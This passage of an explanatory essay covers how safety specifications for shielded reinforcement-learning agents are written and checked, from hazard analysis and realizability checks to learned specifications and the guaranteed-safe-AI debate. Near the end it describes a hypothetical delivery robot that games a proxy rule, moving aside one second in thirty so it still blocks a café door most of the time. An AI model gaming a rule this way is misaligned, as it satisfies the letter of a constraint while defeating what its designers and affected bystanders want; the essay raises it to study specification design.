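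In another case, a military targeting device reset its coordinates after a battery change, and the soldiers using it called a fatal air strike on themselves. The reset worked as its programmers had intended and specified, but the specification did not address how users would interpret the coordinates afterward.

Hollander also mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets from a processor through its cache, a small store of recently used data. Engineers often verify security properties of hardware formally, but this danger stayed hidden for about 20 years. It resembles a hazard without a label, because no formula can prohibit the leak if the specification describes what each instruction computes but not the traces it leaves in the cache.

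Hollander's company sells tools for testing autonomous vehicles, and the slides call spec bugs "perhaps the biggest killer" in AI-based autonomy but give no counts. The examples are good evidence that such failures happen outside the laboratory, but they don't show how often.

### Errors that nobody has counted

All these studies count only the errors that somebody found, and some kinds are easier to find than others. Fonseca and colleagues found 11 bugs in shim layers and two in specifications. If their methods caught 80 per cent of the shim-layer bugs but only 20 per cent of the specification bugs, the true numbers would be about 14 and 10, and specifications would look almost as error-prone as shim layers. These percentages are invented, but it is plausible that the specification bugs were harder to find. Most of the shim-layer bugs stopped a server, which is easy to detect in testing,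 while neither specification bug affected the running systems.

Comparing independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain undiscovered. If one team finds 20 errors, another finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, which leaves five that neither team found. The ACAS X team also found the faulty "do not climb" advice through its own simulations, but the papers do not give the counts needed for such an estimate. The method assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams define safety as distance between aircraft, they will both miss every hazard unrelated to distance, and the estimate will be too low.

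Projects that use formal methods are unusual in that they tend to have expert staff and often address problems with a clear notion of correctness. Jeannin and colleagues say that researchers so often choose collision avoidance as a test case partly because its specification is very clear. Two distances define a near collision, whereas a household robot would need rules about hot drinks, pets, stairs and much else. Specifications for such robots probably omit more than those in these studies, even if they are written just as carefully.

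Publication introduces a bias in the other direction. Researchers have little to write about when a specification is right on the first attempt, and Hollander chose examples because they were striking. But companies may keep their errors private. Zizyte and colleagues could not name the five proprietary systems they tested, so outsiders cannot check whether those systems' faults are typical.

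## Methods for finding errors in a specification

Code reviews, stress tests and sometimes accidents revealed the errors in these industrial systems. Engineers can also search for errors systematically at each stage, from the first list of dangers to the finished shield.

### Listing hazards before there is a formula

Hazard analysis means listing what could go wrong before anyone writes a requirement. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. A team that knows the system works through four steps:

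1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. For the hot-water tank, the losses might be injuries, water damage and broken equipment.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows what controls each part of the system and what feedback it receives. The agent and its shield control the valve and receive the water level. A thermostat controls the heater and receives the temperature.
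3. For each control action, ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. For each dangerous case, ask what could bring it about.

For the tank, step 3 might produce this table:

| Control action | Omitted | Taken | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | The tank runs dry | A full tank overflows | Opening within three seconds of shutting wears out the valve | The tank overflows if the valve stays open |
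| Shut the valve | The tank overflows | A nearly empty tank runs dry | Shutting within three seconds of opening wears out the valve | The tank runs dry if the valve stays shut |
| Switch on the heater | The water goes cold | The heater burns out in a dry tank | – | The water scalds someone |

The first two rows cover everything in the tank's specification. The last row adds scalding, which the specification omits. Step 4 reveals problems outside the formula, such as a level sensor that sticks at 50 litres while the tank fills.

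The method prompts people to think of hazards but does not supply the knowledge they need. "The water goes cold" looks like a mere inconvenience unless someone on the team knows that Legionella bacteria, which cause a severe form of pneumonia, multiply in lukewarm water.

The team can later label each listed hazard with the specification clause meant to prevent it. Any hazard without a clause has been left out of the specification. The analysis does not check whether the formulas are right, so a hazard that has a clause may still be unguarded.

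### Writing requirements in a fixed form

The next step is to turn each entry into a requirement. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts sentences in a restricted form of English, with separate fields for the scope, the condition, the component, the timing and the response. The rule that a valve must stay shut for three seconds might read:

```
upon shut the valve shall for 2 seconds satisfy shut
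```

FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, draws a diagram of its timing and lets the user try it on example runs. The number is 2 because the interval includes the step at which the valve shuts as well as the two steps after it. Someone who typed 3 would get a four-second rule instead of a three-second one, and might notice the mistake in the diagram.

Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a well-known catalogue of specification patterns in 1999. The "absence" pattern requires that something never happens. The "response" pattern, G(p → F q), requires that whenever p holds, q holds then or later. The user chooses when a pattern applies, such as throughout the run or only after some event.

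Both methods supply the outermost G, so writers can't leave it out, which was the most common mistake in the experiments on people. Writers can still choose the wrong pattern. If they choose "response" for the rule that an alarm must lead to a shutdown, for example, the rule becomes a liveness property, which a pure safety shield cannot enforce. Neither method can detect a plausible but wrong number or a requirement that nobody entered.

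### Checking whether a controller could satisfy the formula

Once a specification is written as a formula, a program can check it without information about its intended meaning. A satisfiability check determines whether any trace satisfies the formula, so it catches contradictions. A realizability check determines whether some controller can satisfy the formula whatever the modelled environment does. At this stage, engineers can also run the vacuity and well-separation checks described earlier.

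*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) points out that realizability checks catch only specifications that require too much, not those that require too little.

Synthesis may succeed even when a specification demands far too much. As we saw, no shield exists for the tank if someone types 50 seconds instead of 3 as the minimum time between valve changes, but one does exist for 49 seconds. A valve that must stay open for 49 seconds needs room for 98 litres, so the shield could let it open only when exactly 1 litre is left, and the household would often run short of hot water.

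When synthesis fails, an unrealizable core helps to locate the conflict. This is a set of requirements that no controller can satisfy together, but that some controller could satisfy if any one of them were missing. The simplest way to find a core is to delete the requirements one at a time and restore each one whose deletion makes the rest realizable. For the tank with the 50-second rule, this gives:

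| Deleted requirement | Can a controller satisfy the rest? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Level above 0 | Yes, by keeping the valve shut | Restore it |
| Level below 100 | Yes, by keeping the valve open | Restore it |
| A valve that shuts stays shut for 50 seconds | No | Leave it out |
| A valve that opens stays open for 50 seconds | Yes, by opening it briefly | Restore it |

The core consists of the two level limits and the rule for an open valve, but it doesn't show which of the three is wrong. Raising the capacity limit from 100 litres to 102 would also make synthesis succeed, since 1 + 50 × 2 = 101. A designer who chose that repair would get a shield that provably satisfies the changed specification but sometimes lets the tank overflow.

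A specification can have several cores, and resolving one may leave the others. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, present an algorithm that finds every core. Their example is a lift that serves three floors. The lift must visit every floor again and again, but it must not move up unless someone has pressed a button. If nobody ever presses one, the lift can't leave the lowest floor.

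This specification has six cores, and only the rule against moving up without a request is in all of them. Engineers could therefore make the specification realizable by relaxing that rule alone. If they don't want an empty lift moving about, they could instead keep the rule and relax several of the others.

Maoz and Shalom tested their algorithms on specifications that undergraduates had written for Lego robots, including 40 unrealizable specifications, and on two hardware designs. They found that most specifications had more than one core.

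Patterns make this analysis harder because tools translate them into simpler formulas with extra variables. In one of Maoz and Shalom's examples, a variable `a` starts as false. One guarantee requires `b` to be true at the start, and another requires `b` to always equal `a`. A tool that examines only the guarantees reports those two as the core, although they conflict only if `a` starts as false.

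### Explaining why no shield exists

A core shows which requirements conflict, and a counterstrategy shows how the environment can force a violation, but counterstrategies can be too large to read. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) instead search for the shortest sequence of events that defeats every possible shield.

In their simplest example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the controller chooses a whole number y:

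```
G( (x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x) )
```

If x is 1 now and 2 at the next step, y must then be both greater than 1 and less than 2, which is impossible. To find this explanation, the program writes out the formula for a fixed number of steps and asks a solver whether some choice of x values breaks it for every choice of y values. For two steps, the question is:

∃x₀, x₁ ∀y₀, y₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ φ₁)

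Here φ₀ and φ₁ are the requirements at the two steps. The program tries one step first, finds nothing, and then finds x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2.

In other cases the environment can win only by reacting to the controller. The question then becomes ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁, which lets x₁ depend on y₀. Every unrealizable safety formula has an explanation of this form if the search covers enough steps, but the search is slow. On 16 variants of industrial benchmarks, the faster of two methods took 8 to 14 seconds to search for fixed sequences of up to 100 steps, plus a few seconds of preparation. Searching for reactive strategies ten steps ahead took 6 to 89 minutes.

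Rodríguez and colleagues also describe a drone that must avoid danger zones in turbulent wind. With the default settings in the appendix, the drone can move itself by at most 0.5 units per step along each axis, while the wind can move it by up to 0.6. A steady wind can therefore push the drone into a danger zone whatever the drone does. A reactive explanation for the same drone involves wind that changes direction between steps, which Rodríguez and colleagues consider unrealistic.

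The designers can then restrict the wind in the environment model. If they limit it to 0.5 or less, the drone can always hold its position, but the guarantee no longer covers stronger winds.

The same appendix contains two errors that such explanations can't reveal. According to the text, the drone cannot cross the danger zones, but the formula lets it spend one step in any five inside them. The definition of the zones also joins four circles with "and" where it needs "or". The circles have a radius of 3.5 and some of their centres are at least 10 units apart, so no point lies in all four, and the printed definition leaves the drone nothing to avoid. The researchers' software presumably used the intended zones. Both errors make the specification easier to satisfy, so a realizability check would not detect them.

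### Repairs that remove a protection

When a specification is unrealizable, engineers are under pressure to relax it by adding an assumption about the environment or weakening a guarantee. Either change can leave people less protected.

Programs can generate the missing assumptions. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) describes a method that computes a counterstrategy, which is a way for the environment to stop the controller from meeting the specification. The method then generates assumptions that would rule out the counterstrategy, adds one and tries again. In the paper's example, a controller must issue valid grants again and again, but a grant isn't valid while a "clear" signal is on. The environment can prevent valid grants by keeping both "request" and "clear" on forever. One generated assumption is that "request"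 is off infinitely often. This rules out that counterstrategy, but the environment can still prevent valid grants by keeping "clear" on.

The program discards proposed assumptions that contradict the existing ones, since no environment could satisfy them all and any controller would then count as correct. It can't check whether the remaining proposals are true of the real environment, so Alur and colleagues leave that judgement to the user.

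Kress-Gazit and Torfah illustrate the choice with a controller that grants two processes access to a shared resource. Every request must eventually receive a grant, but the controller may not issue grants while an access signal is off. The environment can keep the signal off forever, so the specification is unrealizable. One repair is to assume that the signal comes on infinitely often. The other is to replace "eventually" with a weaker operator that lets a request wait forever if the signal never comes on.

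If a grant allows a pressure-relief valve to open, the weaker requirement permits the pressure to rise without limit. The assumption is no safer if the signal can fail in practice. The repair software in the Seaquest experiment similarly weakened the specification by deleting two of the requirements to rescue divers. Before accepting a weaker guarantee, engineers should look at a run that the new version allows but the old one prohibited.

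### Comparing the formula with similar formulas

The same comparison can find errors in a formula that has passed every other check. The experiments on people showed that those who choose their own example runs often pick ones that look fine. Mutation produces more revealing runs. A program makes a small change to the formula, such as deleting a clause or altering a number, and finds a run that only one of the two versions allows. A person then judges the run without looking at either formula.

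Suppose the engineers mistakenly wrote two seconds in the valve rule. One mutant changes the 2 to a 3. Only the original formula allows a run in which the valve shuts for two seconds and then opens again, but an engineer who knows the valve would reject that run. Mutation can also expose rules that are too strict. If the formula gives the capacity as 90 litres, a mutant with 100 allows a run in which the level reaches 95. The original forbids this run, but the engineer would accept it.

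The number of possible mutants grows quickly, and many are equivalent to the original specification. Someone also has to choose which kinds of change to try. Changing one number at a time would not reveal that both valve clauses are missing.

Coverage analysis starts from a finished controller. According to Kress-Gazit and Torfah, the analysis changes one output in one state and checks whether the controller still satisfies the specification. If it does, the specification did not require the original output, and the synthesis program chose it.

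They show this with a simpler version of their resource controller, without the access signal. Its specification requires that every request eventually receive a grant and that the two processes never receive one at the same time. One controller waits for requests, and another alternates grants between the processes even if neither has made a request. Both satisfy the specification, so it doesn't determine whether unrequested grants are acceptable.

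The paper suggests adding that requirement by writing G(request ↔ F grant) for each process, but this formula can't be satisfied if a process makes no request at first and makes one later. At the first step, the formula then prohibits all future grants, and at the later step it requires one. A realizability check would catch this immediately. The following version prohibits unrequested grants without that problem, where W stands for "weak until":

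```
(¬grant W request) ∧ G(grant → X(¬grant W request))
```

A shield's list of permitted actions already provides much of this information. Wherever the shield permits both "open" and "shut", the specification leaves the choice to the agent. Without the valve clauses, the shield often permits both only one second after the valve has moved, and an engineer who knows the valve might notice the omission.

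### Simulation with a separate list of hazards

A simulation can test the agent and shield together. But as the earlier experiments showed, it is a poor test of the property if the researchers count only violations of that same property. They need a list of harms from people who did not write the property, such as the team that carried out the hazard analysis. The simulator also has to represent each harm on the list, so it must model temperature if the list includes scalding.

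Engineers can miss a rare harm if they observe too few runs. If a harm occurs in 1 per cent of runs, they need 299 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. An agent trained on the ordinary task may also rarely enter the dangerous states. Engineers can therefore train another agent with rewards for causing the listed harms, to test whether the shield prevents them even when the agent seeks them out.

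### Reading the finished shield

Engineers can also examine the shield directly. A shield is often a table with thousands of entries, so *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) converts it into small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to the state, such as whether the nearest car is less than 20 metres away.

The explanations have three levels. The first is a tree that classifies states as safe (every action is permitted), critical (only some are), dangerous (every action exceeds the risk threshold) or unsafe (a violation has already occurred). The second shows which actions the shield permits in a group of critical or dangerous states. The third shows what could happen after a blocked action. In one example, a car at position 3 approaches an obstacle at position 7. If it keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one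 step and will then collide even if it brakes.

| Test problem | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

For the hot-water tank, such trees would show limits that don't appear in the formula, such as the 93-litre level above which a shut valve must stay shut. If the valve clauses were missing, the trees would not test how long the valve had held its setting.

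A question missing from a decision tree is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong number. The trees use only the features in the model, and Rieder and colleagues take both the model and the specification as given. They measure how understandable the trees are by counting nodes and leave a user study to future work, so it is unknown how many specification errors people would find by reading the trees.

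### Learning a specification from examples

Another way to check a formula is to have a program learn one from examples and compare the two. In the standard version, the program receives acceptable and unacceptable runs and searches for the shortest formula that separates them.

The unacceptable runs are often hard to get. In their survey of such methods, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) note that collecting them can endanger people in areas such as autonomous driving and medical devices. With acceptable runs alone, the shortest matching formula is "true", which allows everything. Some methods therefore look for the strictest formula of a given size. If the tank is never more than half full in the recordings, these methods could set a limit of 50 litres, which is safe but needlessly strict.

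Recordings may also contain errors. The method in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) groups each recording with every run that differs from it in at most k true-or-false entries. For a recording with two steps and two labels, k = 1 gives a group of five runs, including the recording itself. The learned formula has to fit at least one run in each group.

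This tolerance can be risky for safety properties. If a recording shows an unacceptable run, a formula may allow that run as long as it forbids another run in its group. The program could then treat a real violation as a sensor error.

### Asking yes-or-no questions about runs

A program can also generate the examples itself and ask a person about them. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe such a method. It learns formulas for runs that end, in these steps:

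1. The person accepts or rejects a few starting runs.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with those answers and takes the shortest as its current guess.
3. It picks a rival formula and looks for a run that only one of the two allows. If there is none, they mean the same thing and it discards the rival.
4. Otherwise, the person accepts or rejects that run, and the program deletes every formula that disagrees with the answer. If the guess is among them, the rival replaces it.
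5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until no rival is left.

In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point, the program's candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow every pickup. The program presents a run with two pickups and then one delivery, and the person rejects it, which rules out the candidate. The program found the right formula after 16 answers with a plain-language hint, or 20 without it.

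Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas, using a program in place of the person. For 20 of them, the method could ask about any sequence of labels, and for the other 16, only about runs possible in a simulated environment. They repeated each test five times.

| | Any sequence of labels | Only runs possible in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Right formula found, all rivals compared | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
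| Right formula found, three rivals per round | 92 of 100 | 40 of 80 |
| Average number of answers, all rivals compared | 16.2 | 12.5 |

The averages include the ten starting runs. The figures are for a program that compares the shortest rival formulas first. With only three rivals per round, versions that used other orders found the right formula in 64 to 100 of the 100 tests and in 41 to 64 of the 80, except for one version that also found it in 40 of the 80.

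A small number of answers is enough because each one can eliminate a large share of the candidates. If every answer halved them, 20 answers would reduce a million formulas to one. Random runs were much less informative. Among the tests with only three rivals, 135 ended with a wrong formula for an environment. Testing each of these formulas on 60 random runs revealed errors in 3 of them, and 300 runs revealed errors in 21. Engineers who test a shield with random simulations may therefore miss errors in its specification.

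Correct hints reduced the number of answers by up to 16 per cent. Wrong hints did no harm if the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first. When the program used hints to exclude formulas, wrong hints about a specific requirement cut the success rate to 58 of 100.

Real people would also give some wrong answers, and one wrong answer can permanently rule out the right formula. If each answer had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 44 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁶).

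The formulas in the tests were also short, with at most seven symbols, and the program was given each formula's size to within one. In the test that Roy and Huang report, raising the maximum from eight symbols to nine increased the number of candidates from at most 5.1 million to 31.4 million. The tank's clause for shutting the valve has 14 symbols, or 11 in a more compact form. At that rate of growth, there would be over a billion candidates with up to 11 symbols.

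### Hazards missing from the examples and the labels

Questions can uncover a hazard that nobody mentioned, if a label for it exists. Suppose "too hot" is a label but the recordings contain no overheated water. The recordings alone give a program no basis for choosing a formula with G(¬too hot) over a shorter one without it. A program that asks questions would find that the two formulas differ on a run with overheated water and ask the person about that run, which the person would reject.

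The environment model can prevent this question from coming up. In the taxi simulation that Roy and Huang used, a taxi can't deliver a passenger without picking one up first, so the program treated "eventually deliver" and "pick up, then deliver" as the same requirement. If a model of the tank wrongly ruled out overheating, the program would likewise treat a formula that prohibits overheating and one that doesn't as equivalent.

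If there is no "too hot" label, the earlier proof applies, so neither a learned formula nor a person who sees only the labels can distinguish a harmless run from a scalding one.

Showing the person a full simulation, including the temperature, would help. They might then accept one run and reject another with the same labels. No formula agrees with both answers, so the program would have no candidates left. The person could have made a mistake, but if the contradiction persists, it is evidence that a label is missing.

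### Whether a formula can reveal its own omissions

It seems plausible that only methods with information from outside the formula can find an omitted hazard. Suppose a program reads a formula and lists the hazards the formula omits, and we give it the tank's formula without the valve clauses. The correct list includes rapid switching if the house has an ordinary valve, which wears out, but not if the valve can switch any number of times without wearing out. The program receives the same formula in both cases, so it gives the same list and is wrong in one of them. Giving it the environment abstraction as well doesn't help, because the water behaves the same way in both.

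Checking the formula can suggest where to look for errors. A check can find a label that appears in no clause, or a rule for shutting a valve but none for opening it. Someone then has to decide whether the gap matters. A language model that reads the labels "open" and "close" might suggest that the specification omits valve wear, but it would be using what it learned about valves in training, which is information from outside the specification.

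Such information is necessary, but it must also concern the hazard in question. Engineers can run thousands of simulations and learn nothing about scalding if the simulator does not model temperature, and a team doing a hazard analysis will miss Legionella if no member has heard of it.

| Method | Requirement too strict | Requirement too lenient | Omitted hazard with a label | Omitted hazard without a label |
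|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | No | No | If the team thinks of it | If the team thinks of it |
| FRET and patterns | Some wrong operators | Some wrong operators | No | No |
| Satisfiability and realizability | Only if no controller can satisfy it | No | No | No |
| Vacuity checks | No | If a clause has no effect | No | No |
| Mutation and coverage | If a person accepts a prohibited run | If a person rejects a permitted run | Only if a mutant uses the label | No |
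| Simulation with a separate list | If performance suffers | If the harm is on the list and occurs | If it is on the list and occurs | If it is on the list and the simulator includes it |
| Decision trees | If the reviewer notices | If the reviewer notices | If the reviewer notices | If the reviewer notices that a feature is missing |
| Learning from recordings | If an acceptable run breaks the formula | If an unacceptable run satisfies it | Only if the recordings include it | No |
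| Yes-or-no questions | Yes, for short formulas and correct answers | Yes, for short formulas and correct answers | Yes, if the model permits the hazard | Only if the person sees more than the labels |

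## Whether writing the property is harder than computing the shield

Whether writing the property is harder than computing the shield can depend on whether "harder" means needing more human labour, needing more computing time or making mistakes easier to miss. Writing the property seems harder in that a computer can solve a safety game by itself, but finding an omitted hazard takes someone who knows about it.

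### Hours of work and hours of computation

Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, calls writing specifications "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems. Rozier had used model checking on designs for automated air traffic control and recorded how long the work took. The inputs in the table are the formulas and a model of the system.

| Study | Human work on the inputs | Computation |
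|---|---|---|
| First design | Over 100 hours | Under 10 hours |
| Larger follow-up with many possible designs | Over 1,000 hours | 1,620 runs of about 5 minutes, or 135 hours |

With the inputs for validation and fault analysis, the human work on the follow-up came to more than 2,000 hours.

These figures are the best available, but they only partly support the argument. Rozier does not divide the hours between the formulas and the model. Even if only a fifth of the 1,000 hours went into formulas, those 200 hours would exceed the computing time. But modellers often simplify a system until a computer can handle it, so some of the human work may have gone into keeping the runs short.

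For shields, researchers have reported only the computing time. Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the hot-water tank, each in two seconds or less, but they do not say how long they spent on the properties and the environment abstractions.

Rozier also asks where specifications should come from. At NASA, some critical systems never had formal requirements, and other projects defined them only when testing began. Where requirements existed early, a single sentence might mix a definition of the system, a rule for its behaviour and a legal argument that it complied with regulations. Programs can extract formulas from existing code, but any mistakes in the code then become part of the specification, and a team that hasn't written any code yet can't use this method.

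Rozier also asks how a team can tell that its specification is finished. Rozier reviews automatic checks for satisfiability, vacuity, realizability and coverage, but none of them compares a formula with what people want.

### Checking the answer

A synthesis program's output is easy to check without trusting the program. The program outputs a winning region, and a second, much simpler program can confirm that the region contains the starting position, that it contains no error state, and that from every position in it, whatever the next observation, some action keeps the system in the region. For the tank, this takes one pass through at most 602 positions. If a bug in the synthesis program had put an unsafe position in the region, the check would find it.

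A formula has no such check, because the intent it should match is not written down. If the designers wrote their intent down precisely enough for a program to compare it with the formula, they would have a second specification, which could also be wrong. Comparing two independent specifications can still expose mistakes, but not a hazard that both leave out.

This difference is the strongest reason to call specification the harder part. It doesn't depend on how many hours the work takes, and faster computers won't remove it.

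### When the computation fails

A project can still fail because the shield takes too long to compute. Deciding whether any controller can satisfy an LTL formula of length n takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, growing roughly like 2^(2^n). This is 65,536 for n = 4, about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Restricting the formulas to safety properties does not remove this worst case.

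Part of the growth comes from what the automaton has to remember. Suppose the valve must be open exactly when a user requested water three seconds earlier:

```
G(request ↔ XXX open)
```

The automaton must store the last three requests, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Increasing the delay to 30 seconds adds only 27 symbols to the formula but raises the number of combinations to 2³⁰, or about a billion.

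Few safety properties need such a long memory. The tank's formula has 35 symbols, and its automaton has six states besides the error state. A rule that a condition must always hold, such as G(level < 100), needs only one state besides the error state.

Solving the resulting game takes time proportional to its size, so it is cheap if the game is small and the shield can observe everything that matters. But the number of positions multiplies with every part added to the model. Take several tanks of the same kind on one water main, with a rule that no two valves may shut in the same second, because the pressure surge could burst a pipe. The rule links the tanks, so the shield has to consider them together:

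| Tanks | Positions, at about 600 per tank |
|---|---|
| 1 | 600 |
| 2 | 360,000 |
| 3 | 216 million |
| 4 | 130 billion |
| 10 | 6 × 10²⁷ |

According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states. A program that lists every position would therefore probably be unable to handle four tanks. At a billion positions per second, ten tanks would take about 190 billion years, even though the time is linear in the size of the game.

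People can sometimes avoid this problem. If each of the ten valves may shut only in its own second of a ten-second cycle, the rule holds automatically. Ten separate shields, one per tank, with about 6,000 positions each, are then enough, though they restrict the agent more than necessary. Symbolic methods, which process large sets of positions at once, may also help.

Incomplete observation makes the shield harder to compute. If the tank had only a float switch that showed whether it was more than half full, the shield would have to track the set of levels consistent with the readings so far. A hundred levels have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. Only the 5,050 unbroken ranges can occur in this case, but many systems have no such structure.

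In a probabilistic model, the shield needs a probability for each level instead of a list of possible levels, so there are infinitely many states of knowledge. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for such models is hard or even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Most verification problems for several agents in a distributed setting are also undecidable. A shield can remain safe by permitting only actions confirmed to be safe, but it will then block some harmless ones.

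### The environment model

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of shielding is the need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations, rather than the formula or the computation. They consider such a model unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, and in their experiments they found it worth the effort.

Rozier hopes that synthesis will eventually remove half the work on inputs, because it derives the system from the formula. Shielding brings back part of that work because it needs a model of the environment. "The tank must never overflow" takes one line to write, but the model needs a maximum inflow, which depends on the pipe and the pressure in the mains. A year of measurements would not prove that the pressure can't rise above the highest value recorded.

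People are harder to model than physical equipment such as pipes. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) describes a mobility device for children with disabilities. As a child's motor and mental skills develop, the device's model of the child goes out of date, and so do the requirements for how much the device should help. Standards and development processes mostly assume that engineers can finalize the requirements before a system goes into operation.

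Modelling the system may take more work than writing the property, but designers are more likely to discover mistakes in the model because they can compare it with the real system.

### Safety properties and reward functions

Designers who don't write a safety property usually have to express safety in the reward instead. A complete reward function must settle every trade-off between safety and performance, whereas a safety property only separates permitted behaviours from forbidden ones. In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving example, temporal logic can require a car to stay in the correct lane and obey the speed limit and traffic lights, while the learning algorithm deals with how smoothly a particular passenger likes to travel. Könighofer and colleagues add that the reward function can be simpler with a shield, because the agent need not learn what the shield enforces.

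With the property G(level < 100), the designer does not have to set a penalty for letting the tank overflow. Suppose that an overflow would save one unit of energy in every later second, and the discount factor is 0.99. The total saving is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 units, so a single penalty of 50 would not deter the agent. A designer who relies on penalties has to know this figure or guess high enough.

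A safety property also gives the agent less reason to go to extremes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a system can satisfy a specification completely, after which there is nothing more to optimize. With a reward that has no upper limit, the agent can always gain more. Learning the reward from data is also difficult, because most kinds of data fit several reward functions, no matter how much is collected.

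These arguments favour the property only for hazards that somebody has included in it. Splitting the requirements between the reward and the property also creates a new way to omit a requirement. The person who writes the reward may assume that the shield prevents valve wear, while the person who writes the property assumes that the reward penalizes it.

### A collision and a blocked doorway

Collision avoidance can be written as a short property. For aircraft, a single clause can forbid near collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues count collision avoidance among the specifications that engineers write routinely. Rozier's work on drones includes other short properties, such as a rule that a sensor's readings must change at a physically possible rate. An altimeter that shows an aircraft falling faster than gravity would allow breaks this rule and is faulty.

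Even here, the clause covers less than people want. The ACAS X researchers agreed on what a near collision was, but they still had to decide what counted as safe advice, and that choice greatly changed the number of faults they found. Road traffic also involves other people's behaviour. Abeywickrama and colleagues quote a UK Highway Code rule that drivers should return to the left as soon as they can after overtaking, without cutting in. Returning sooner leaves less room in front of the overtaken vehicle, so a designer has to choose a distance.

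Another rule is that drivers should not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Suppose a car pulls out and the driver behind brakes. That driver may be reacting to the car, or may have been about to turn off anyway, and the recorded positions and speeds could be the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether the driver would have braked if the car had waited. An LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time, so it can't compare what happened with what would have happened. The designers could add a label "caused braking", but then the program that computes the label has to make that comparison.

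Harm to a bystander's interests has the same problem, and it also has no agreed definition. Suppose a delivery robot waits outside a café between jobs, partly blocking the door. The café's owner loses customers compared with having an empty pavement, but is better off than when a van used to park there. Before anyone can write a formula, someone has to decide which comparison counts and whether losing a few customers is a harm at all.

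The designers might settle for a proxy and forbid the robot to block a door for 30 seconds in a row. If waiting there earns a higher reward, the agent can learn to move aside for one second in every 30, which satisfies the rule but still blocks the door 97 per cent of the time. Forbidding the robot to stop within 2 metres of any door would close this loophole, but the robot might then wait on a nearby wheelchair ramp. Each proxy is short and easy to enforce, so the hard part is finding one that still matches what people want once an agent optimizes against it.

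### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The same disagreement appears in a larger debate about advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. A shield similarly needs an environment abstraction and a property, but in their proposal "safety" covers the most important requirements of any kind, including ones that are not safety properties in the technical sense.

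They want the specification to encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model to cover every future effect that matters to it. They rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges the system by intuition |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets |
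| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties |
| 4 | Formulas that use concepts learned by neural networks |
| 5 | Formulas that AI assembles from parts people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context |

The tank's formula belongs at level 3. A general rule against harm would have to be at level 4 or above. At level 4, the network's concept of harm would serve as a label, with the same problems as any label that may be wrong.

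Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it. They also warn that proxies for harm tend to fail when a capable system optimizes against them, so the specification may have to be very accurate.

Critics see the difficulty of writing the property as a reason to doubt the approach for the most serious threats. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, so a rule against false content would miss it. Engineers can specify that a program must resist attacks, but it is much harder to specify that the program must never damage anything else. A series of ordinary requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, and no specification describes every server on the internet.

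One reply is that useful guarantees don't require a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. These examples are convincing, but they only partly answer the objection. A synthesizer that refuses everything on a list will still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on it, which is an omitted hazard in the sense used for shields.

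They also reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This is a fair answer to anyone who proposes a reward function instead, but it doesn't make the specification easier to write. They expect AI to help by suggesting specifications, criticizing them and finding cases on which two candidates differ. Finding such cases already works for short formulas, as the experiments with yes-or-no questions showed. Whether a model can suggest hazards that nobody mentioned is still largely untested.

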